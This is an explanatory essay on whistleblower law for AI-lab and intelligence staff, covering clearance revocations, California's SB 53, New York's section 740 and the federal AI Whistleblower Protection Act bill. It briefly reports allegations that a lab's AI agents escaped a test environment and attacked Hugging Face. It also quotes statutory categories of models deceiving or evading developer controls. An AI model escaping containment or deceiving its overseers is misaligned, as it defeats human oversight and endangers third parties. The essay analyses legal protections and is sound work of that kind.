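1. She has 90 days from the notice of revocation to appeal within the agency. The agency can accept a late appeal if she shows good reason, such as never having received the notice.
2. An inspector general investigates and reports to the agency head within 180 days, unless she agrees to an extension or the inspector general decides in writing that more time is necessary. She should have a chance to present evidence and witnesses.
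3. The agency decides whether the revocation was retaliation. If it finds that it was, it must restore her as nearly as practicable to her former position.
4. If she loses, she has 60 days to appeal under procedures set by the Director of National Intelligence, who must notify the intelligence committees of the outcome.
5. Once she has exhausted the agency's process, she can also ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an external review. The inspector general can refuse. If the inspector general accepts, two inspectors general from other agencies join the panel, and the one who handled her original complaint cannot sit on it.
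6. The panel has 180 days to finish. It may only read the file rather than hear witnesses. If it finds retaliation, it can recommend that the agency restore her position or reconsider her clearance.
7. The agency head has 90 days to respond to the recommendation.

The year-long suspension, the two reviews and the response could take 815 days in total, not counting the time the employee needs to file or the time the agency and the inspector general take to make their decisions.

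Another weakness is that agency heads make the final decision. Under Directive 19, they must "carefully consider" an inspector general's recommendations but need not follow them. For example, under an agreement at OPM, the government's personnel agency, the inspector general makes recommendations and the director decides. The external panel can then make another recommendation to the same director.

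### Burden of proof and remedies

In a clearance case, the evaluator first has to show that her disclosure was a "contributing factor", meaning that it played some part in the revocation. The agency then has to show by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that it would have revoked her clearance anyway. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, an agency defending a job action has to meet a higher standard, "clear and convincing evidence".

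The person deciding a clearance case must also give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat to national security. Suppose the evaluator proves that her manager was angry about her report and asked for a security review the next day. The agency replies that the review found she had once taken a phone into a secure room, and that this alone made her a serious risk. The person deciding the case can defer to that assessment and still doubt that the agency would normally revoke a clearance for such a lapse. She could try to show that colleagues who did the same kept their clearances. But she may struggle to get their records, and the agency can say that her access made her lapse more dangerous.

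If a person who has lost her clearance wins her case, the agency can give her back pay, related benefits, travel expenses and up to $300,000 in compensatory damages. Directive 19 also lists legal fees. Section 3341(j) gives her no right to sue over the merits of the revocation and does not authorise a court to review the agency's decision or the Director's. She must therefore win inside the executive branch, usually before the agency that revoked her clearance.

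### What the outcomes show

The intelligence community's inspector general had staff evaluate how agencies handled reprisal complaints, but never published the results. Kevin Poulsen reported in The Daily Beast in 2018 that the evaluation had examined 190 cases at six agencies, and that the agencies had ruled for the employee in only one, which took 742 days.

One success in 190 is about half of one percent. The agencies did not necessarily decide the other 189 wrongly. Some employees who face discipline for ordinary reasons will claim retaliation as another way to fight it, and weak claims lower the success rate. A settlement may also leave no formal finding. The cases involved more than clearances, and they predate the 2022 amendments, which extended the protections.

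But the figure is still bad news for the evaluator. If only one complaint in ten had been sound, 19 employees should have won. She could also reasonably judge her chances by the record and stay silent, even if most of the decisions were right. To find out whether agencies are rejecting good complaints, outsiders would need to re-examine a random sample of closed cases. The external panel cannot do this because it sees only cases that employees bring and the inspector general accepts.

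### Cleared staff outside intelligence

If the evaluator works for the Energy Department outside its intelligence office, she has to split her complaint between two offices. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a federal guide, directs complaints about clearances to the agency's inspector general. She would report most other reprisals to the Office of Special Counsel, which can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to correct them.

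| Retaliation | Who investigates | Who decides | Court review of the reprisal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job action against most civil servants | Office of Special Counsel | Merit Systems Protection Board | Yes, in a federal appeals court |
| Job action against intelligence staff | An inspector general | The agency head | None under section 3234 |
| Loss of clearance, in any agency | An inspector general | The agency head, with an appeal to the Director of National Intelligence | None under section 3341(j) |

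If managers demote a whistleblower, she can eventually get an independent decision. But if they arrange for her to lose her clearance and then remove her for lacking one, *Egan* prevents the Board from reviewing whether the revocation was justified.

The Special Counsel and the Board have also become less independent of the President. In February 2025, Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the Special Counsel, and Cathy Harris, a member of the Board. Dellinger dropped his lawsuit in March, after an appeals court allowed his dismissal to take effect, and the D.C. Circuit upheld Harris's removal in December. For about six months in 2025, the Board had too few members to decide appeals, until the Senate confirmed a new member in October. An employee who accuses officials close to the President can no longer assume that the people judging her case are secure in their jobs.

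### Revocations by presidential order

In 2025 President Trump began to revoke clearances by name, without the usual review. In a memorandum of March 22, he told every agency to cancel the clearances of listed people because their access was "no longer in the national interest". ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) names Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Liz Cheney among them. In August 2025, Trump revoked the clearances of another 37 current and former national security officials.

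The March list also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had held a clearance for more than two decades. He had represented the whistleblower behind the 2019 Ukraine complaint, and Trump had called him a "sleazeball" and suggested suing him for treason. In February 2025, Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. Four days later, a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke his clearance. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, later agreed in an interview that the revocations had been "fun".

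Zaid's loss of his clearance also hurt whistleblowers. The government denied him access to a complaint he had helped a client file, and he turned away numerous people who asked him to represent them. If the evaluator wants legal advice about secret test results, she needs a lawyer who can lawfully see them. An agency that controls her lawyer's clearance can weaken her case by revoking that clearance, even if she keeps her own.

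On December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government not to enforce the memorandum against Zaid while his lawsuit continued. Ali found that the government had revoked Zaid's clearance solely because he represented whistleblowers and other clients opposed to the government. He concluded that Zaid would probably prove that the revocation violated his freedom of speech, his right to due process and his clients' right to choose a lawyer.

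Ali could decide those questions despite *Egan* because no agency had assessed whether Zaid was a security risk. Zaid challenged the lack of any individual process, as the employees in *Greenberg* had challenged the government's methods. Four other judges in the same court had ruled similarly for law firms whose staff Trump had targeted.

The ruling is narrow, however. PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney who represented whistleblowers* reports that Ali said agencies could still revoke Zaid's clearance through their normal processes for independent reasons. The government said in January 2026 that it would obey the order but did not rule out trying again on new grounds, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*.

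The government also appealed. The D.C. Circuit heard the case on May 14, and Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) lists it as awaiting a decision. The same day, a government lawyer told the court that a President could revoke someone's clearance because of race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the revocation (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). If the court accepts that argument, courts will be unable to review even openly retaliatory revocations.

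Even a victory for Zaid might not help the evaluator much, because her managers are unlikely to say they are punishing her. They would more probably report a security concern and let the agency's trained staff investigate it. That would produce the kind of individual judgment that courts refuse to examine, which makes a disguised reprisal safer for the agency than an open one.

The case of Frank Kendall, Air Force Secretary under Biden, may fall between the two. In August 2026 the administration revoked his clearance, claiming he had disclosed sensitive information about the jet Qatar gave Trump. Kendall denies disclosing anything classified. He hired Zaid to represent him and said he would sue, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his security clearance* (2026). Unlike the March memorandum, the revocation rests on a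 specific accusation. Under Ali's reading of the law, a court would need to know whether security officials assessed that accusation or the administration only announced it.

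## What California and New York law protects

A private lab can't revoke anyone's security clearance, but it can fire an evaluator for warning people about its model. No federal statute protects lab staff who report a danger that involves no violation of law, so they depend mainly on the law of the state where they work, which for many is California.

### California's general statute

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code forbids employers in every industry from retaliating against an employee for reporting something she has reasonable cause to believe violates the law. The protection covers reports to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also covers testimony to a public body holding an inquiry.

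California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the responsible authority. Officials must keep the caller's identity and information confidential during the initial review, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for state legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Section 1102.5 does not protect contractors or reports of dangers that break no law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that AI labs often hire contractors to test their models and that many new AI risks are not clearly illegal. Before 2026, therefore, the statute probably would not have protected the evaluator's warning.

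### Which companies and employees SB 53 covers

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Its whistleblower provisions, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107*, 2025). Most of its other provisions require AI companies to disclose information about safety (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The law applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer now, but labs rarely publish how much computing power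 they use, so an employee may not be sure the law covers her employer.

Within those companies, the full protection goes only to a covered employee, who must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
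- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The evaluator's job is to find out whether models could help someone make a weapon, so she almost certainly qualifies.

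### Which dangers a covered employee can report

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's disclosure rules. She can also report that the developer's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities break no law.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The model must also do one of three things:

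- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The evaluator's finding fits the weapons category. Her employer might answer that the model only repeated publicly available information, which the law excludes. She would not have to disprove this, because she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The employer also could not defeat her claim by showing that the model was small, because the Labor Code covers risks from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes.

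An employee covered by the law can report a danger before it has harmed anyone. The law uses a list of incidents to determine which employees it covers, and most of those incidents involve actual harm. The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that the law mostly protects employees only after a problem has caused harm, but that seems to be a misreading.

SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful government activity can be very dangerous, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. If the evaluator's lab had supplied the model to a federal agency, SB 53 might not protect her for warning about how the agency used it.

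### Where a covered employee can take a warning

SB 53 protects covered employees who warn the attorney general or a federal authority. It also protects those who report internally to their superiors or to other covered employees who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, even in an emergency. Luskin found it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, because other provisions let covered employees use the state hotline and require the attorney general to report to the state legislature.

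LawAI and Luskin both say that a member of Congress may not count as a "federal authority", so the evaluator would be safer reporting to the state attorney general than to her senator. Intelligence staff, by contrast, have a statute written for reports to Congress.

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents covered employees from making these disclosures. This would rule out the kind of consent requirement that whistleblowers alleged in OpenAI's contracts. The developer also may not make contracts that stop covered employees from reporting violations of law under section 1102.5.

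Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting these dangers and violations. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. Even if the evaluator's managers ignored her write-up, the board should learn of it within about three months.

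An employee may use the internal channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. An honest but careless report could therefore leave her unprotected if the company found out who she was. LawAI notes that the law does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify the person who made a report. If the report concerns a failed test that only one person ran, the company would probably not need to investigate to identify her.

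All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a notice posted at work or in writing at least once a year. Remote and new staff must also receive notice.

### If the lab retaliates

According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a covered employee who sues must show that her protected activity was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This test is harder for the employer than the one an agency faces in security clearance cases.

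She can also ask a court for an injunction before trial. The court must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether the developer's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. If the court orders the lab to keep the evaluator employed, she might keep vesting equity while the case continues, although the lab could still discipline her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, a court can award her reasonable legal fees.

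### How the disclosure rules protect other staff

SB 53 also helps employees who have no responsibility for safety, because it creates new rules for companies to break. The main ones are:

- A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it must follow that framework.
- When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.
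- It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally.
- Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident involving its frontier models to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
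- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

Breaking any of these rules violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. SB 53 expressly preserves that right. LawAI describes this as the first time employees have been protected for correcting a lab's claims about its safety framework, although they can make those corrections only to the authorities.

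Suppose a software engineer at the lab reads the evaluator's test report. She works on billing, so SB 53 probably does not protect her if she warns the attorney general about the danger itself. But if the lab says in a published summary that the model gives no useful help with biological weapons, she can report the false statement. If the lab promised in its framework not to release a model that failed this test, she can also report the broken promise.

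If the lab published the failed result and its framework allowed managers to accept the risk, it would probably have broken no rule, and she would have less to report. Labs write their own frameworks, so they can also avoid firm promises. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make. A vague framework would reduce transparency and also weaken whistleblower protection, because employees would find it harder to identify a violation.

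California's lawsuit over OpenAI's July 2026 hacking incident shows why false statements matter. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped the test environment. An employee who had noticed those signs might have struggled to argue that the escape threatened 50 people or $1 billion of property. She could more easily have argued that the public assurances were false, if they concerned the management of catastrophic risk.

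### How legislators narrowed the bill

Senator Scott Wiener had proposed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Wiener's early drafts of SB 53 were also much broader than the final law. The table compares the enacted text with the version the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025.

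| Provision | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | All employees of a large developer, plus outside firms that help it manage catastrophic risk and those firms' staff | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Casualties | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Cyberattacks | Those the model conducts or assists | Those the model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
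| Lawful federal activity | Not excluded | Excluded |

Lowering the casualty figure was the only change that made the law more protective. Legislators made many of the other changes in early September, narrowing the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's later analysis. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had objected to a special whistleblower law for one industry. They argued that existing law already protected reports of illegal conduct, and that companies needed a clear standard because researchers often disagree about what is risky.

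Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly, and that he took the labs' worries about trade secrets seriously.

The trade secret argument is weak because SB 53 never protected disclosures to competitors or the press. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets before passing those reports to other officials. A contractor's confidential report could go through the same process with little extra risk. Gandhi's argument about unfair use is stronger, since even a mistaken report can lead to an expensive investigation, but requiring reasonable cause already deals with much of that problem.

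It isn't clear who asked for each change. The San Francisco Public Press reported that, according to Wiener's spokesman, the discussions involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and in November 2025 he said he had no plans to update the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, wanted a tougher version after its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

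### Criticisms of SB 53

Critics say it is too unclear which employees are covered. LawAI explains that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights can cause a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, and that they are often best placed to judge a danger. The yearly notice could also help, because a lab would struggle to deny that an employee was covered after sending her one. But the lab could send notices to as few people as possible, and employees who didn't receive one might stay silent rather than test the definition in court.

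The exclusion of contractors is harder to defend. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, yet it does not protect those evaluators if they tell the attorney general that the published summary is wrong. LawAI suggests a contractor who works full-time for one lab on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. Someone hired for a two-week test probably could not.

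Luskin calls the casualty threshold arbitrary and difficult to prove. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that no comparable state law has such a threshold. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, and an employee needs only a reasonable belief that the risk meets the threshold, but she still has to estimate how many casualties a new technology could cause before she knows whether the law protects her.

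The single-incident rule could exclude harms that build up gradually. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate events at different times. A defender could say the rule keeps the law focused on sudden catastrophes, for which the attorney general most needs early warning. The rule would not affect the evaluator, since one biological attack could easily injure more than 50 people. It could exclude a colleague's finding that a model was giving many users dangerous medical advice, but that danger would also fall outside the three categories of catastrophic risk.

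California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.002 percent of revenue. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer makes a false safety statement, so the maximum state fine for firing the employee who reported the statement could be a hundredth of the maximum for the statement itself. LawAI says a lawsuit for damages may deter companies more than the fine does. However, Luskin says SB 53 doesn't spell out rights to back pay or to compensatory or punitive damages, and expects litigation over what courts can award. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) says the bill left unclear who should enforce the whistleblower provisions.

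An official who receives a credible warning may have no clear power to act on it. LawAI says that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law. The attorney general can pass a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but SB 53 does not require any of them to respond.

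The attorney general may have more power under older laws. On November 16, ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported the state's suit over the Hugging Face attack. California is suing under its unfair competition and nuisance laws and is seeking an injunction and penalties. If the court accepts that unsafe AI development can be a public nuisance, a future attorney general could try to use the same theory after receiving a warning like the evaluator's. In this case, though, the state sued only after the attack.

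### New York's broader protection

New York Labor Law section 740 is a general whistleblower statute, like California's section 1102.5, but it covers dangers as well as violations of law. It protects workers in any job who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The statute sets no casualty threshold, and LawAI says that a significant harm to one person can be enough.

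Section 740 also covers individual independent contractors who are not themselves employers, so a freelance tester in New York could have protection that one in San Francisco lacks. An employee of an outside testing company might not be protected when reporting a client, because the statute concerns the conduct of a worker's own employer.

Before going to a public body, a worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger. The evaluator had already given her managers her write-up, so she could probably meet this condition. SB 53 lets covered employees go straight to the attorney general.

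The table shows how these laws apply to five people who know about the failed test, assuming that the lab is a large frontier developer and that each person reports to an official whom the relevant law recognises.

| Insider | Reports only the danger | Reports a false safety statement |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator employed in California | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
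| Billing engineer employed in California | Probably unprotected | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Freelance tester in California | Unprotected by either law | Unprotected by either law |
| Any employee in New York | Protected by section 740 | Protected by section 740 |
| Freelance tester in New York | Usually protected by section 740 | Usually protected by section 740 |

New York's law is better for most of these people, but an employee can't simply choose it. California's Labor Code applies to people whose employment contracts are under California law, and someone who works in San Francisco would normally have to rely on it.

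### Frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025. Legislators first passed a version that protected employees and contractors from retaliation, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* noted that the proposal never used the word "whistleblower".

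Hochul then sought to replace the bill with language close to SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press reported that, after negotiations with the bill's sponsors, New York decided to rely on its existing whistleblower law instead of special terms for AI staff. This was probably good for whistleblowers, because copying California's definition of a covered employee would have added little to section 740 and might have confused people about their rights. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly. Section 740 should protect workers who report that their employer has not done so.

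According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. Lab employees there can use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since January 2025 has covered good-faith reports of violations of law and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

### The New York attorney general's appeal to AI workers

On September 17, 2026, New York began "actively soliciting" complaints from people at AI companies (Clark, 2026, *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*). Attorney General Letitia James asked workers to report unsafe or illegal practices in AI development through a secure online portal that accepts anonymous complaints. Her alert did not name a company or an investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026).

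Even without the RAISE Act, New York Attorney General Letitia James can act against companies that fail to take reasonable care of personal data, and she has wider civil powers over privacy, hacking and fraud. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) reports that in November she set up a unit to protect New Yorkers from harms caused by AI. An insider with a credible warning therefore has a better chance of having it read.

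The appeal did not change who has legal protection. A lab employee in California who told New York's attorney general, Letitia James, about a violation of law could probably rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to government agencies generally. If she reported a danger but no violation, SB 53 might not protect her, because James is not on its list of recipients. She would be safer taking that warning to California's attorney general first.

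### Reports and lawsuits so far

Starting January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to produce an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The first annual report should show whether lab staff are using the law, but it won't include complaints that stayed inside a company.

In June 2026, after SB 53 took effect, a former xAI engineer sued the company in a California state court, alleging that it fired him in retaliation for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, his concerns included safety and discriminatory bias. Bias would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, but section 1102.5 could protect his warnings about it if he reasonably believed that the bias was illegal.

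## Warning of a danger that breaks no law

The evaluator's managers probably broke no law when they used a model that had failed its test. If she were a civil servant outside the intelligence agencies, the Whistleblower Protection Act could still protect her warning, because it covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Congress has never given AI lab staff similar protection, although a bill introduced in 2025 would do so.

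### The federal danger standard

The Whistleblower Protection Act does not define a substantial and specific danger. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit gave three factors for recognising one:

1. How likely the harm is. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.
2. When the harm may occur. Harm in the near future is much better evidence of a specific danger than harm in the distant future.
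3. What the harm would be. More serious consequences make the danger more substantial.

Teresa Chambers, who brought the case, was chief of the U.S. Park Police. She had told *The Washington Post* that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the law protected this disclosure. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required employees to predict a catastrophe.

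Likelihood is the hardest factor to establish for many AI warnings. Before the evaluator's model could hurt anyone, someone would have to want a biological weapon, get past the safeguards, obtain materials and carry out the work. Her managers could call this chain speculative. She would do better to report what the model produced, how many attempts it took and which steps it left for the user to solve. Timing helps her because the model is already in use. A colleague who warned that a system might escape human control in ten years would have a weaker claim, even if the possible harm were far greater.

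### Why fraud law covers few safety warnings

Two federal laws protect some private-sector whistleblowers, but Congress wrote both in response to financial scandals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report certain kinds of fraud or violations of SEC rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, gives stronger remedies, including double back pay, to people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. It can also apply at privately held companies.

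Neither law protects an employee for reporting a danger alone. If the evaluator's lab told investors that the model had failed its weapons test and that the lab would sell it anyway, she would probably have no fraud to report. Her protection would depend on what the lab had told investors rather than on how dangerous the model was.

Officials have also read these laws narrowly. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the bill of that name, reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the public company itself. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries' employees in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to contractors' employees in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). Someone at a private testing firm that works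 for Google might therefore be protected for reporting fraud against Google's shareholders, but her claim would still have to concern fraud.

Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense. This provision applies beyond fraud and public companies, but it would not help the evaluator, because she has no offense to report.

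### Two warnings compared

Suppose two employees who test models at a California lab each discover a danger. Warning A concerns a 2 percent chance of one incident that would kill 400 people. Warning B concerns one incident that will almost certainly kill 40. Both dangers come from a model's help with a weapon and could happen within a year, and neither involves a violation of law.

The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the toll:

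- Warning A: 0.02 × 400 = 8 deaths
- Warning B: about 1 × 40 = 40 deaths

By this measure B is five times worse than A, and A would match it only if the chance of the incident rose to 10 percent. But only A meets SB 53's size threshold, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

| Test | Warning A: 2% chance of 400 deaths | Warning B: 40 near-certain deaths |
|---|---|---|
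| SB 53's size threshold | Passes | Fails |
| Federal danger standard, if the employee were a civil servant | Arguable | Passes |
| New York's section 740 | Probably passes | Passes |
| California's section 1102.5 | Fails | Fails |

Under the federal standard, B is an easy case because the harm is near, grave and almost certain. A is harder because an agency could call a 2 percent chance improbable. But the Federal Circuit did not set a minimum probability, and nobody would board an airliner with a 2 percent chance of crashing. The result would probably depend on how the employee got the figure. If she guessed it, a judge might well call the danger speculative. She would have a much better case if a safeguard failed in 10 of 500 trials and any such failure could release the weapon design.

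New York's statute uses almost the same words as the federal one. New York courts need not follow the Federal Circuit, but they could reasonably start with its factors. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, though Illinois now protects such reports too.

California's general statute covers neither warning, because it requires reasonable cause to believe that someone has violated the law. In practice, however, the employee with Warning B might meet that condition. A company that goes ahead knowing that 40 people will almost certainly die may be committing a crime, and she would not have to prove that it was. The other employee would find that argument much harder to make.

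SB 53's threshold is less exact than it looks. Warning B would meet it if the incident would also seriously injure 11 people. It might also meet it if 40 deaths was only the most likely figure and there was, for example, a 5 percent chance of 60, since that could itself be a material risk of more than 50. An employee could therefore weaken her claim by giving officials a single precise estimate instead of an honest range.

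Under SB 53, a danger that passes the threshold must also be specific and substantial, so A's low probability could be a problem there too. The threshold can only exclude people whom a danger standard alone would protect. Sayidali and colleagues are right that the federal approach is broader and better suited to uncertain risks.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would apply a version of the federal danger standard to private employers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it as S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R. 3460.

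#### Who could report

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no minimum for computing power or company revenue and does not require an employee to have safety duties. The billing engineer and the freelance tester in California, who now have little or no protection if they report a danger that breaks no law, would both qualify.

#### What they could report

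The bill protects three kinds of report:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law related to AI, or committed during its development, deployment or use;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The first category would probably have covered the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's defences against foreign spies. SB 53 could cover a warning like that only if it fell under the law's narrower definitions of catastrophic risk or concerned a breach of its disclosure rules.

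An employee need only reasonably believe that the conduct falls into one of these categories. Luskin stresses in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the employee would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. Luskin describes the test as good faith, but the bill's wording is stricter, since an honest belief can still be unreasonable.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the AI whistleblower bill. They argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not contain these words.

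Their concern is justified, although the "reasonable belief" test reduces the burden they describe. The evaluator has a fairly good case because her managers read her findings and used the model anyway. But suppose the lab had responded to Warning A by adding a filter that cut the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, reducing the expected deaths from eight to two. The employee and her managers would disagree about whether that was an appropriate response, and the bill gives no way to decide. The wording might also leave her unprotected if she went to a regulator before the company had had time to respond.

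A defender of the phrase could say it stops employees from reporting risks that a company is already handling well. Congress could do that more clearly by adopting New York's rule that a worker must normally tell a supervisor first.

#### Whom they could tell

Under the bill, employees could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or someone else at the company who they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or act. The bill would make clear that reports to a senator are protected, which is in doubt under SB 53. It would not protect disclosures to the press or the public.

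It is less clear whether a state attorney general would count. The bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without requiring a federal one, but Gitau and colleagues recommend expressly adding state officials. An employee shouldn't have to risk her job on how a court would interpret that phrase.

The bill protects only a "lawful act". An evaluator who broke into a colleague's account to get evidence, or gave classified results to someone not entitled to see them, could lose the bill's protection even if her warning was correct.

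#### What they could recover

The bill forbids employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for a protected report, or to discriminate against her in other ways. She would first complain to the Labor Department. If it did not issue a final decision within 180 days, and the delay was not due to her bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. An employee who won would get:

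- her job back, with the seniority she would have had;
- twice her lost pay, with interest;
- compensation for other losses, including lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees;
- any other appropriate remedy.

Under the bill, a whistleblower could not sue more than six years after the retaliation, more than three years after she knew or should have known the key facts, or in any case after ten years. The bill doesn't specify whether the earlier or later of the first two deadlines applies. Gitau and colleagues read it as the later, which is probably what the sponsors intended, because the ten-year limit would have no purpose if the earlier one applied.

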